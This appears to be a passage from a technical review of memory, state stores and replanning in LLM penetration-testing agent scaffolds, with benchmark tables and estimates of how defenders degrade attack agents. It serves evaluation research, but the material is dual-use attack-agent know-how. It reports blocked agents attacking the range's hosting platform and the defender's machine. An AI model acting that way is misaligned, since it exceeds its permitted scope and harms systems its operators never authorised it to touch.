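*The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared masking with summaries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. Min and Chen compared truncation with summaries on AppWorld and on OfficeBench, a set of office tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

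| Test | Model | Full history | Truncation | Masking | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.1 | 53.2 | – | 76.8 |
| AppWorld | MiniMax-M3 | 85.3 | 62.7 | – | 74.8 |
| OfficeBench | GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.1 | 62.1 | – | 78.9 |
| OfficeBench | MiniMax-M3 | 82.1 | 68.8 | – | 84.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3-32B | 17.0 | – | 15.0 | 16.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3-32B (thinking) | 23.0 | – | 24.6 | 24.8 |
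| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4 | – | 54.8 | 53.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8 | – | 35.6 | 36.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | 40.4 | – | 36.4 | 31.4 |

Truncation did clearly worse than summaries in all four comparisons, with the damage concentrated in the harder tasks. On AppWorld with GPT-5.6 Luna, truncation barely affected the easy tasks but cut success on the hard ones from 69.8% to 18.5%. The average number of steps rose from 12.1 to 30.0, which suggests that agents were redoing work they had forgotten. Min and Chen set small context windows so that compaction would happen within short tasks, so these results show how much forgetting hurts performance but not how often it would happen in practice.

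Masking performed about as well as summaries, and both roughly halved the cost of a run in most configurations. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking, where both methods reduced success and summaries reduced it more. Summaries also tended to make runs longer. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, runs averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that summaries obscure signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. An attack agent might likewise keep trying a blocked route if its summary left out how often that route had failed.

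These results probably overstate how well masking would work for attack agents. A software agent that loses a file's contents can easily reopen the file. An attack agent that loses a scan result must repeat the scan, which may set off an alert, and a new firewall rule may block it. Masking would also remove a password that appeared only in a tool output, unless the agent had repeated it in its reasoning.

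Lindenbauer and colleagues also found that masking, when set up as worked best in one scaffold, performed drastically worse in another until they retuned it. A poor result from a single trial of a memory method may therefore reflect the setting more than the method.

### Accuracy as the context fills

An assessor can avoid summaries by keeping the whole record in a very large context window, but this also has a drawback. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured it in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, using 50 short tasks taken from a practice network. Each task had one clearly correct response, such as finding a particular credential in earlier output and using it. The researchers padded the context with real tool outputs and session histories until it filled a chosen share of the window, and ran each combination three times.

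Accuracy fell from 94% to 78% when the context was 60% full, and to 61% when it was 80% full. In 42% of failures at higher loads, the model ignored relevant information from earlier in the context. In another 31%, it invented tool outputs.

The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024, so the exact percentages are out of date. The same percentage also represents very different amounts of text, because their context windows ranged from 128,000 to 1 million tokens. An agent can probably still fail to use a password that is in its context, so a log showing that the password was available doesn't settle whether memory was at fault.

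### Lost findings in attack runs

Deng and colleagues also read 200 logs of failed attacks by five open-source attack agents. They classified 18% of the failures as context forgetting, in which the agent found credentials early but no longer had them when it needed them. The only more common category, missing tools and incorrect tool syntax combined, accounted for 26%.

Deng and colleagues argue that summarising modules matter less as models improve, because those modules compensated for small context windows. When they replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, the five agents' scores on a set of web challenges moved closer together, from a range of 27–39% to 40–49%. But the agents differed in many ways besides memory, so this is only weak evidence about summaries in particular. Deng and colleagues list keeping state outside a degrading context among the problems that better models won't remove. The losses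 in *CompAct-Bench*, with much newer models, also suggest that the problem has not gone away.

Peng and colleagues compared attack frameworks and identified memory management as a key factor. In some cases, they found that poor memory management made a multi-agent design worse overall. They conclude that success on long attack chains depends on whether the agent records critical findings correctly, retains them and keeps using them. However, their targets were undefended web challenges, and the frameworks differed in other ways besides memory.

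The most direct evidence from long intrusions comes from Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues. In sessions of more than eight hours, the scaffold began to summarise earlier messages as the record approached the limit of the context window. The summaries lost credentials and reconnaissance data, and the agent then rescanned machines and retried routes it had already completed.

The researchers responded by having the agent save its findings to a file for each machine, and by restating important information in the operator's messages. Both measures reduced the loss but did not end it. The researchers observed the loss while running the tests and did not study it experimentally, so they have no measure of how many findings the agent lost or how many machines it missed as a result. But the repeated work they describe is what we would expect from *CompAct-Bench* when summaries omit something important.

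### When delay causes forgetting

At the technology company, the undefended run lasted about four hours and the defended run about twelve, so only the defended run passed the eight-hour mark, when memory loss appeared. Some of the drop in machines taken may therefore be due to the agent losing its findings, with the defender contributing only by making the run longer. This is an inference that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did not test.

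Several facts suggest the effect was limited. The agent had taken over the company's central account system well before the eight-hour mark, so this kind of memory loss can't explain anything up to that point. The later runs by Balassone and colleagues ended well short of eight hours, yet the attacker still took fewer machines on average against the same defender model than in either undefended session. On the two-organisation range, the agent took every machine in its longest undefended session, so a long session doesn't necessarily prevent success.

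The number of hours an agent runs is also only a rough guide to how much compaction has occurred. The record grows with the text that the model and its tools produce, so an agent that waits an hour for a slow tool adds almost nothing to it, while one that reads long logs may fill its context window quickly.

The eight-hour problem could plausibly explain part of one result, but it does not explain the zeros in that study, because all of those runs ended in under seven hours. The problem will matter more as evaluators run longer tests.

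Simple arithmetic shows how large the effect could become. Suppose each compaction keeps a given fact with probability 0.95, a figure chosen for illustration. If losses are independent, the probability that one fact survives ten compactions is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

and the probability that a plan needing three such facts survives is

$$0.95^{30} \approx 0.21$$

If the undefended run had needed only three compactions, the plan would have survived with probability $0.95^{9} \approx 0.63$. A defender who stretched the run to ten compactions would cut the plan's chance of survival from 63% to 21%. If success depended only on that plan, the agent would appear to retain about a third of its undefended performance, even though the defender had blocked nothing.

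The independence assumption is probably too pessimistic. Three passwords listed in the same summary entry may all survive or all vanish, in which case the plan's chance is closer to 0.60. Entries that survive once may be more likely to survive again. Min and Chen found that 20.5% of unsupported plans and decisions reappeared in the next summary and 5.3% three summaries later, whereas a constant 20.5% survival rate would leave about 0.9% by then. However, the summariser may have written some of those entries again rather than carried them over, and passwords may behave differently from invented plans.

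The agent can also rediscover a lost fact, but this takes time and may set off the defender's alerts. It may be impossible if the defender has closed the route the agent used the first time.

A defender who delays an attacker benefits from this forgetting if the attacker uses the same scaffold, but an assessor shouldn't count it as a lasting limit of the model.

An evaluator could estimate how much of the defender's effect comes from memory loss by counting the compactions in a defended run and forcing the same number in an undefended one. Suppose an agent compromises 10 machines with no defender, 7 with no defender but forced compactions, and 5 with a defender. Memory loss would then account for roughly 3 machines of the 5-machine drop. The split is approximate because forgetting an alternative route does more harm once a defender has closed the main one.

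## Stored state and facts that defenders make false

A scaffold can protect a finding from compaction by copying it into a state store, but the copy can become stale if a defender changes the network.

### How a state store works

A store may hold open services, credentials, failed attempts and tasks still to do. The agent in *APT-Agent* (Li, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) logs only the step number, the command and whether it succeeded, because full tool outputs used more tokens and tended to overwhelm the prompt.

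In many designs the model writes its own notes and nothing checks them, so an invented finding can stay in the store for the rest of the run. The 2026 version of PentestGPT, an influential attack-agent framework, uses ordinary code to control what enters the store. As Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Big Enough to Break Out*, the code accepts an observation only if it is an exact excerpt from real tool output. This keeps out inventions, but a genuine excerpt can still contain false information if it comes from one of the decoys that *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes.

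Peng and colleagues sort the memory of existing attack agents into three forms: notes inside the context, external stores, and trees or graphs that serve as both plan and memory. The table lists trees and graphs separately because they tend to fail differently.

| Form | How entries get back to the model | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notes in the context | The scaffold includes them in every prompt | Important entries get buried among the rest |
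| External notes or database | The agent looks them up, or the scaffold retrieves the closest matches | The agent may not look, or the search may miss |
| Task tree | The scaffold shows the current branch | Findings on one branch are hard to reuse on another |
| Graph | The scaffold shows the entries linked to the current step | One false entry can affect every step built on it |

The scaffold must show a stored fact to the model as well as keep it. In the 2026 PentestGPT, the planning model receives the open tasks, a few recently closed ones, six recent observations and whatever the current tasks depend on. An older observation can stay in the database for the whole run without reaching the planner again. An assessor who finds a password in the database therefore can't assume that the model's input included it when the model made its decision.

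### From PentestGPT's task tree to a database

The original PentestGPT, published in 2024, kept a task tree listing what the agent had tried, what it had found and what it should explore next. One model session maintained the tree, another turned the chosen task into commands, and a third shortened the tool output. A person ran the commands. The tree was text in the context window, so it used more of it as findings accumulated. According to Lovelace and colleagues, PentestGPT beat plain language models in its original evaluation on 13 practice machines, but loss of session context was still the most frequent cause of failure.

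Later versions moved more of the state out of the model's view. Peng and colleagues report that PentestGPT v2 shows the model only the path from the root of the tree to the current task, with short summaries of the other branches. When the agent finds a new credential, the scaffold can reactivate a dormant branch. The version that Lovelace and colleagues tested keeps its state in a database and starts every model call in a fresh session.

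Lovelace and colleagues compared this version, running Claude Opus 4.8, with the 2024 design running Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. The newer system solved all three practice machines, while the older one solved the easiest and completed about half the subtasks on the other two. The model, the scaffold and the degree of automation all changed together, so the comparison can't show how much the database contributed.

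A second experiment tested memory more directly by giving each system extra notes on the areas it had already explored. The newer system succeeded in all 17 trials, 9 without the notes and 8 with them. The researchers tested the older system with notes only on the easiest machine. It needed an average of 2.4 cycles with or without them, but the notes nearly tripled its reasoning time per cycle.

This null result is only weak evidence against the notes, because the targets were too short to cause forgetting. The newer system never repeated a discovery task with the same objective, with or without the notes. The experiment does show that consulting memory can hurt an agent. During development, the model that carried out tasks sometimes stopped to consult the notes, and in one case these lookups used so many turns that it ran out one step short of full control of the machine.

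### Intentest and its graph of verified facts

*Staying on the Attack Path* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents Intentest, an attack agent that stores its state as a graph of facts and intents. A fact is something the agent has confirmed by running a tool. An intent is a direction to explore, and the scaffold rejects any intent that isn't based on at least one stored fact. In the stalled run from earlier, the fact "this password works" would support the intent "log in to the file server", and a successful login would add a new fact.

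Wang and colleagues compared Intentest with five other agents on web challenges from past capture-the-flag competitions. All six used the same model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with at most 40 rounds per task. The percentages imply 34 tasks: 11 easy, 11 medium and 12 hard.

| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentest | 100.0% | 90.9% | 75.0% | 88.2% |
| VulnBot | 72.7% | 36.4% | 25.0% | 44.1% |
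| Claude Code | 81.8% | 45.5% | 0.0% | 41.2% |
| Pentest-R1 | 72.7% | 27.3% | 8.3% | 35.3% |
| PentestGPT (task tree) | 63.6% | 27.3% | 0.0% | 29.4% |
| PentestAgent | 18.2% | 9.1% | 0.0% | 8.8% |

Intentest scored about 44 percentage points higher than VulnBot, the strongest baseline, with the same model. This is good evidence that the scaffold can double a measured score, but much weaker evidence that the graph caused the improvement.

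Wang and colleagues call the graph the decisive factor, but they never ran Intentest without it, because removing it would have meant rebuilding the system. They use VulnBot as their example of an agent without graph-based state, but Peng and colleagues describe VulnBot as organising its tasks in a graph and keeping past successes in a searchable database. Intentest and VulnBot also differ in their tools and in how they divide the work. When an Intentest task runs out of time, for instance, the scaffold gives the model a little more time to record partial findings.

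Claude Code may have scored some of its zeros simply because it gave up early. Its instructions allowed it to report failure, and its failed runs on hard tasks ended after 20.5 rounds on average, about half the number available.

VulnBot's failures do suggest that it handled state poorly. In long runs it mistook its own machine for the target and searched there for the flag. In other cases the flag appeared in the middle of a long tool output, and the summary left it out.

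### Speed and capability

Wang and colleagues removed one component from Intentest, which searches a library of past attacks and recommends what to try next. Without it, Intentest solved the same tasks but needed more rounds. The recommendations cut the average number of rounds from 10.8 to 7.2 (about 33%) on successful medium tasks and from 18.3 to 9.4 (about 48%) on successful hard tasks.

So the component made the agent more efficient but did not extend what it could solve. The library also cannot be the reason Intentest outperformed the other agents, since it still did so without the library.

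However, whether a component appears to improve efficiency or capability depends on the round limit. The hard tasks that the agent solved without recommendations took more than 18 rounds on average, so at least one would have failed under a 15-round limit. The recommendations might then have appeared to add capability.

A defender can impose a similar limit by detecting the agent before it finishes. A component that only saves rounds in an undefended test could therefore raise the success rate in a defended one. Nobody has tested this with Intentest. Some challenges here had fixed protections such as a web application firewall, but no defender was present.

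### Permanent facts in a changing network

Intentest's facts are immutable, so an entry stays as it is once the scaffold has stored it. This suits a static range.

In the stalled run, an agent with such a store could add the failed login as a new fact, but the old entry would still list the administrator's password as working. The old entry could also support new intents, because the scaffold checks whether a fact is in the graph, not whether it is still true. Wang and colleagues describe no way to withdraw a fact. A capable model might notice the conflict and ignore the older entry, but it would have to do so with little help from the store.

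Li and colleagues openly made a similar assumption. APT-Agent keeps no log of its initial scans because the results were "stable and reproducible" on Metasploitable 2, a deliberately vulnerable practice machine. That was sensible for a target that never changes. On a defended network, the agent would need those earlier results to notice that something had changed.

Records of failure can go stale too. APT-Agent logs failed commands so that it won't repeat them. If a command failed because a machine was restarting, the log would keep the agent from retrying it once the machine was back up. An assessor might then see an agent that gave up on a usable path, when the model was only following an outdated log.

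### How quickly a plan can go out of date

Some simple arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose each stored fact has a 10% chance per hour of being made false by the defender. This rate is only for illustration, since no study has measured one. The probability that a given fact is still true after eight hours is

$$0.9^{8} \approx 0.43$$

and the probability that a plan resting on three independent facts is still valid is

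$$0.9^{3 \times 8} = 0.9^{24} \approx 0.08$$

Slow agents are affected most. The same plan would have a 28% chance of still being valid after four hours and a 2% chance after twelve, roughly the lengths of the undefended and defended runs at the technology company. These losses add to any information the agent loses through summaries.

As with summaries, assuming independence is probably too pessimistic. If one password reset made all three facts false, the plan's chance after eight hours would be closer to 43%. The constant rate is also unrealistic, because a defender is likely to make many changes soon after detecting the attack and few before. Li and colleagues mention a 2020 planning model by Schwartz and colleagues with a similar decay, in which the defender's countermeasures gradually reduce what the attacker knows. Schwartz and colleagues validated the model only in simulation.

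If the agent had confirmed all three facts within the past hour, the plan would have at least a 73% chance of being valid. If the plan were no longer valid, a fresh check would let the agent find out before it used more turns on it, but the agent would still have to find another way in.

### Timestamps and replaced facts

An alternative to a permanent record is one with dates. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with 468 real facts that changed over time, such as which team an athlete plays for. When the store kept every version without dates, a small model answered only 32.7% of questions correctly and a larger one 68.4%, even though the current version was almost always at the top of the results. Showing the year of each version raised the scores to 98.3% and 95.7%, close to the 98.3% and 97.9% the models scored when the store overwrote old versions.

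Keeping dated versions of stored facts has an advantage over overwriting them, because a replaced entry may still be useful to an attack agent. For example, an old password may still work on a machine the defender overlooked. Overwriting can also remove unrelated facts. With one method Murshed tested, the smaller model deleted facts about people the new information didn't mention.

A store may also record a change but not use that record when retrieving facts. Graphiti, an open-source memory system, correctly marked most of the outdated facts in Murshed's test, but its default search did not use the marks. A model reading the search results answered 59.3% of questions correctly. When Murshed moved the facts still marked as valid to the top of the results, the same model scored 89.3%. An assessor who saw only the answers could easily have blamed the model for the lower score.

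Models vary in how well they handle an outdated fact shown alongside its replacement. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave two small models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers were newer. When one statement held the answer and the other three were unrelated, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the researchers replaced an unrelated statement with an outdated version of the answer, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. Many of the outdated answers matched common knowledge, and the new ones contradicted it. The effect may be smaller for passwords, because a model has no prior reason to favour one random password over another.

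Wrong dates can do more harm than none. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, gave models an outdated note alongside the current value from a trusted tool. When the note was dated later than the current value, models with 4 and 8 billion parameters followed it more often, by 52 and 56 percentage points. A scaffold could accidentally misdate an old password in this way if it copied the password into a new summary and gave it the summary's date. These models are far smaller than the ones in serious attack evaluations, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

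### Changes that nobody announces

In all these tests, the model receives both the old fact and the new one. An attack agent rarely receives the new one. A defender who changes a password doesn't send it to the agent, and a timestamp shows how old a stored entry is but not whether it is still true.

Two 2026 benchmarks come closer to this situation. *STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) tested whether models notice that new information has undermined an old memory without contradicting it. In one example, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg, and the assistant should stop planning bicycle commutes. The best model scored 55.2% across 400 such scenarios. The models included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so newer ones may do better. An attack agent has to make a similar inference when a defender isolates a machine that other routes depend on.

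Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, went further by giving agents no hint that anything had changed. They had agents repeat tasks in simulated everyday apps over six episodes and altered the underlying data after the third. In one task, a friend's phone number passes to someone else, and an agent relying on its notes pays a stranger. They also did matching runs without the change to separate its effect from the difficulty of the task.

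Agents that reused stored answers succeeded 83.4% of the time before the change and 18.4% after it. Agents without memory succeeded 68.9% of the time after the change, so reusing stored answers had become much worse than having no memory. The agents that reused answers also took 143 irreversible actions on the wrong target, while agents without memory took one.

Ren and Zhang then stored each answer with a short list of the facts it depended on and had the scaffold check those facts before reusing the answer. The success rate fell only from 80.7% to 70.6%, and each success cost about a quarter less than with no memory. This is strong evidence that the design of the store can cause a collapse in success that looks like the agent's failure to adapt.

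*BlindToChange* (2026) warns that checking everything scales poorly and that an agent can only check the assumptions it thinks of. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) argues that a check is worthwhile only when the result could change what the agent does next. A policy that selected checks this way reduced the resources used for checking by 33.9% compared with a fixed policy.

### The missing test with live defenders

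No published benchmark appears to measure whether attack agents revise outdated findings while a live defender changes the network. The closest is *ZERO-APT* (Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which tests an attack agent against a language-model defender. The defender looks for the attack in system logs, and a judge then tells the attacker what revealed it, which makes adapting easier than in a real intrusion. The main scores cover whether the attack succeeded and whether its steps followed logically, so they don't show how often the attacker relied on outdated facts.

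Results from everyday apps could be wrong for attack agents in either direction. In Ren and Zhang's tests, a payment to the wrong person goes through without an error, whereas an attack agent that tries an outdated password gets a failed login, which gives it a reason to doubt its notes. But re-checking a password can set off an alert or lock the account, while checking a contact list is harmless, so an attack agent may have good reason to check less often than an office assistant would.

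An evaluator who runs defended tests already has most of the data needed to measure this. The defender's log shows when each password, route and machine changed, and the agent's store shows which facts it held at each turn. Comparing them gives the share of stored facts that were false at any given turn, and the number of turns between each change and the agent's last attempt to use the old fact. One agent might drop an invalid password after a single rejection, while another might keep trying it for thirty turns.

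## Replanning after a blocked step

An agent with accurate notes still has to notice when a step fails and decide whether to retry, switch to another route or stop. If it switches, it also has to choose the new route.

### Repetition that looks like adaptation

In *Where Cyber Agents Struggle*, Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues (2026) distinguish retrying, which repeats or repairs a plan, from replanning, which changes the strategy. They count a response as meaningful adaptation only if the agent does something like revise the assumption behind the failed step, supply something the step needed, or gather evidence about why it failed. Switching tools while keeping the failed assumption counts as repetition. In one recurring case, agents assumed that one account's credentials would work for another and kept trying them with new tools.

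The researchers gave complete logs from two attack scenarios, neither with an active defender, to a panel of five judge models. For the four main attacking models, the judges found no meaningful adaptation in 92 of 115 judgments (80%). Those judgments cover only 23 runs and no human checked them, so the percentage is a rough guide. The runs were also the ones that made the most progress in each configuration. An agent running Claude Opus 4.5 was a clear exception. It gave up on one way of obtaining credentials, switched to another and completed the objective.

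The scaffold can also prevent an agent from noticing a failure. In this system, a validator, which is a second call to the same model, checks whether each step worked. It sometimes accepted the start of a program as proof that the program had done its job. The judges named the validator or another part of the scaffold as a contributing cause in 124 of 145 judgments across all the models. A validator like this could easily miss a defender ending a program seconds after it starts, and the log would show a failure to adapt even though the agent never detected the setback.

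An agent that notices a failure may not change its plan. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports that small models recognised useless search results but mostly kept searching. A scaffold can stop the search after a run of useless results, but this may happen just before useful ones would have appeared.

### Three kinds of scaffold

| Scaffold | Who notices the failure | Who decides to retry, switch or stop | Where the next option comes from |
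|---|---|---|---|
| Reason-and-act loop | The model, from the latest output | The model, turn by turn | Whatever the model proposes from its context |
| Planner and executor | The executor, which reports back | The executor retries within a limit, then the planner decides | The planner's overall plan |
| Search over a tree | Code that records each result on its branch | Mostly a score for each branch | The most promising open branch |

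A reason-and-act loop keeps no separate record of alternatives, so replanning depends on what is in the model's context and which options it generates. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) reports that agents on capture-the-flag tasks made most of their progress in the first 20 steps. After that, they tended to give up prematurely, repeat failing commands or start over.

*Cochise* (2026) describes a typical design that splits the agent into a planner and executors. The planner keeps the long-term state, creates a new executor for each task, and discards that executor afterward. This reduces context and cost, but the split isn't strictly necessary, because a simpler agent without it also carried out successful attacks on the same test network.

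A separate planner helps with setbacks only if it can revise its plan. A classical planner searches through actions with explicit conditions and effects, and *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) points out that it will find a valid sequence if one exists. That guarantee covers only the network as described to the planner. Zheng and Zhu tested Aurora, an agent that uses such a planner to write its whole attack in advance. Against their weakest defender, Aurora succeeded in all 80 runs across four scenarios. In a fifth scenario, where they had blocked the main route beforehand, it succeeded in 4 of 20 runs.

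A tree records the alternatives to a blocked step. Peng and colleagues describe how an agent can return to the parent of a failed step and take another branch. But *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* reports that the original PentestGPT's tree makes it difficult to represent loops back to earlier points. A tree may therefore help an agent less when it needs to revisit an old route than when it needs an untried alternative.

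### PentestGPT v2's planner

Deng and colleagues built PentestGPT v2 to take more of these decisions out of the model's hands. Its planner estimates how difficult each branch of the attack tree is, using four signals:

- The estimated number of steps remaining. In a pilot, the model's estimates were off by 4.2 steps on average but ranked the branches fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.71), so the planner uses them only to compare branches.
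- Confidence in the evidence. A password that has worked scores highest, and a guess based on little more than an open service scores lowest.
- The share of the context window already used, because models become less accurate as it fills.
- The past success rate on the branch.

The planner gathers more information when a branch looks difficult and goes ahead with the attack when it looks easy. For branches in between, it prompts the model to choose. It closes branches that still look very difficult after repeated attempts.

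Deng and colleagues started with GPT-5.2 and basic command-line access, then added one component at a time to find out what each contributed. None of the tests had an active defender.

| Configuration | Short web challenges solved (of 104) | Practice machines taken (of 13) | Company network machines taken (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With better tools | 68% | 9 | 2 |
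| With the planner as well | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With memory as well | 85% | 12 | 4 |

Better tools gave the largest gain on the web challenges, which typically take one to three steps, but no gain on the company network, where a successful attack links five to ten steps. On the network, the planner and the memory each added one compromised machine.

The planner's 9-point gain on short tasks is fairly convincing, because scores on that test varied by only 2 to 3 points between trials. The evidence on longer tasks is weaker, because results on the 13 practice machines varied by about one machine between trials, as much as memory appeared to add. The researchers also added memory last, so the table shows how much it helped an agent that already had the planner. Memory might have helped by a different amount without the planner.

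PentestGPT v2 also explored more branches per machine than the original (7.8 versus 3.2) and switched routes sooner (after 5.1 steps versus 12.4). On one hard machine, the original failed 47 times to crack a stolen password and never changed its approach, while the new version switched approaches and succeeded. A reference library supplied the technique that worked, so the success was not due to the planner alone.

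An agent can backtrack too often as well as too rarely. Deng and colleagues varied how strongly the planner avoided difficult branches. The agent completed 73.8% of subtasks at a middle setting, where it backtracked 34% of the time, compared with 68.4% when it backtracked 12% of the time and 69.8% when it backtracked 51% of the time.

The planner failed on one of the 13 practice machines because it closed a branch after the agent's first attempts failed. On that branch, the agent had correctly identified an unusual service with no public documentation. Deng and colleagues conclude that their signals can't distinguish a route that is difficult but workable from one that needs an original idea.

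### Adding an evaluator and a planner in stages

Bouchari and colleagues ran GPT-5 in three scaffolds. The simplest was a single executor. The next added an evaluator, which scores the executor's reason for each action and can block the action. The last added a planner, which explores the target and writes a plan for the other two. Each scaffold attempted 30 undefended web challenges three times, with a limit of 50 steps.

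| Scaffold | Solved at least once | Solved all three times | Successful runs (of 90) | Average steps | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | 19 | 12 | 45 | 31.6 | $0.90 | 337 s |
| Executor and evaluator | 19 | 14 | 50 | 28.8 | $0.64 | 799 s |
| Planner, executor and evaluator | 19 | 16 | 53 | 24.1 | $0.59 | 926 s |

The extra parts didn't enable the agent to solve any new challenges, but they made it more consistent and cheaper to run. An assessor who counted only challenges solved at least once would have seen no difference. Consistency probably matters more against a defender, because a failed first attempt may alert the defender.

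The extra parts also nearly tripled the average time. That does no harm on a fixed target, but it gives a live defender longer to respond, so an agent that takes fewer steps could still do worse in a defended range.

Much of the planner's benefit seems to come from a better start and earlier stopping, not from recovery. The planner identified the right weakness in 23 of the 30 challenges, and the agent solved 19 of those. In failed runs, the agent with a planner tended to quit after about 40 steps, once it judged the plan wrong. Bouchari and colleagues describe no stage where the planner writes a new plan. Quitting saves money when the plan was wrong from the start, but it would be a mistake if a defender had closed one route and left others open.

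### When routes close and reopen

On a range that doesn't change, past success and repeated failure are both good evidence about a route, but a defender can make that evidence out of date. On the two-organisation range that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used, the defender's firewall rules shut the attacker out, but the next reboot would have cleared those rules. An agent that had permanently ruled out the blocked routes would not have retried them after the reboot.

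PentestGPT v2 can reopen a branch when it finds new credentials, but Deng and colleagues describe no similar check for changes in the network.

A success rate also falls slowly after the defender blocks a working route. Suppose a route worked eight times before it was blocked. After three failures its success rate is still 8/11, or 73%, and it reaches 50% only after eight. The other signals may react sooner, but confidence in the evidence could add to the delay if the planner still gives the highest score to a password that used to work. Deng and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, which is that the agent can't tell a convincing decoy from a real vulnerable service.

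Tuning on fixed targets adds to the problem. Deng and colleagues chose their rule for closing branches using 30 recorded runs on retired practice machines. The strictest rule they tried wrongly closed 8.4% of branches and wasted an average of 2.1 attempts on hopeless ones, while the most lenient wrongly closed 1.2% and wasted 6.9 attempts. They settled on a rule in between. On a defended network, some correctly closed branches would later become usable, which favours a more lenient rule, but each wasted attempt could also set off an alert, which favours a stricter one. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

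Persistence has mixed effects outside security too. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) reports that the agent trained with the longest horizon persisted best on tasks needing recovery. But it did worse on some tasks that agents trained with shorter horizons already solved, partly because it kept correcting work that was nearly finished.

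Zheng and Zhu provide some evidence from testing four attack agents, all using Claude Opus 4.7, against three strengths of defender, with 100 runs for each combination. The weakest defender detected almost nothing, so those results are close to an undefended baseline. ZERO-APT is Zheng and Zhu's own agent. A person carried out PentestGPT's commands. The last column divides the result against the strongest defender by the result against the weakest.

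| Agent | How it replans | Weakest defender | Strongest defender | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZERO-APT | A planner revises the route after a detection or a dead end | 94% | 52% | 55% |
| Claude Code | The model decides turn by turn | 94% | 37% | 39% |
| PentestGPT (task tree) | The model updates a text tree | 70% | 12% | 17% |
| Aurora | It follows a fixed plan | 84% | 0% | 0% |

ZERO-APT and Claude Code performed equally well against the weakest defender but were 15 points apart against the strongest. An undefended test might therefore miss a real difference between scaffolds.

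Replanning may not explain the whole gap, however. After a detection, ZERO-APT received an explanation of what had exposed it, while Claude Code learned only whether it had succeeded. In a separate test, the researchers merged ZERO-APT's planner and executor into one loop and removed the explanations. Success fell from 79% to 42%, and the share of backtracks that led to a successful step fell from 66% to 19%. Because they made both changes at once, the test can't show how much the planner contributed.

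The defender also never altered the network. When the defender detected an attack convincingly enough, the framework cancelled the attacker's gains for that round and banned the actions involved. The agents therefore had to choose a new option after a clear signal, but didn't have to work out for themselves that a route had closed.

To find out whether the gains from PentestGPT v2 or the staged scaffolds carry over to a network that a defender is changing, an evaluator would need to test the agent with and without its planner, both with and without the defender. If the planner added 10 points undefended and 25 points defended, 15 of the 25 points would come from helping the agent cope with the defender. The evaluator should also record how many times the agent tries each route after it closes and how often it returns to a route that has reopened, because a planner could improve one of these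 and worsen the other.

### Who ends the run

The evaluator also decides when to stop some runs. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ended one defended run on the two-organisation range for "prolonged attacker inactivity" and the other for "prolonged idle cycling". They give no fixed criterion for either.

A lack of progress can be misleading, as an undefended session on the same range shows. The agent took 8 machines in its second session. In the third, it spent ten hours re-confirming access it had already gained and finished with only 3. In the fourth, it took all 16. The sessions were also used to compare agent configurations, which may explain part of the jump. But if testing had stopped after the third session, the best undefended result would have been 8 machines.

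A score based on the number of machines taken over can also miss reasonable replanning. After the defender blocked its address on that range, the agent noticed the problem and switched to a route that partly avoided the block. It reached some login prompts but scored zero because it had no valid passwords.

Some of the agents' persistence came from operators, who sent "continue" when an agent paused. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did not measure how often this happened or how much it helped. If agents pause more often after setbacks, these messages would raise scores more with defenses than without them.

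Results from other long tasks suggest the effect could be noticeable. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 665 runs on research-engineering tasks. The agent itself ended 66% of them, typically after about a third of the available time. Agents tended to stop just after submitting work, whether or not it had improved their score. Similar runs that kept going gained another 4.8 points out of 100 by the deadline. Restarting the task whenever an agent quit raised scores by 4.4 points, but restarting after a stretch without improvement did no better than simpler policies that used the same amount of time. These numbers may not carry over to real intrusions, which, unlike these tasks, don't give the agent a score as it works.

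Restrictions on targets also affect what a blocked agent can do. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, some blocked agents began attacking the platform hosting the range and the defender's machine, until the researchers declared both out of scope. This restriction keeps the test fair, but an agent that runs out of permitted options may look as if it has given up.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that evaluators should state such protocol choices. For a defended test, this includes stating who could end a run and on what grounds, how many times the operator told the agent to continue, and whether the same rules applied without the defender. If the evaluator stopped a run, the report should give the agent's progress up to that point and mark the run as unfinished.

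## Tool feedback and faults in the test setup

The scaffold shortens a tool's raw output, sometimes rewrites it, and adds its own messages before passing it to the model. A defender's block and a crash in the test setup can then look the same to the model.

### From raw output to the model's context

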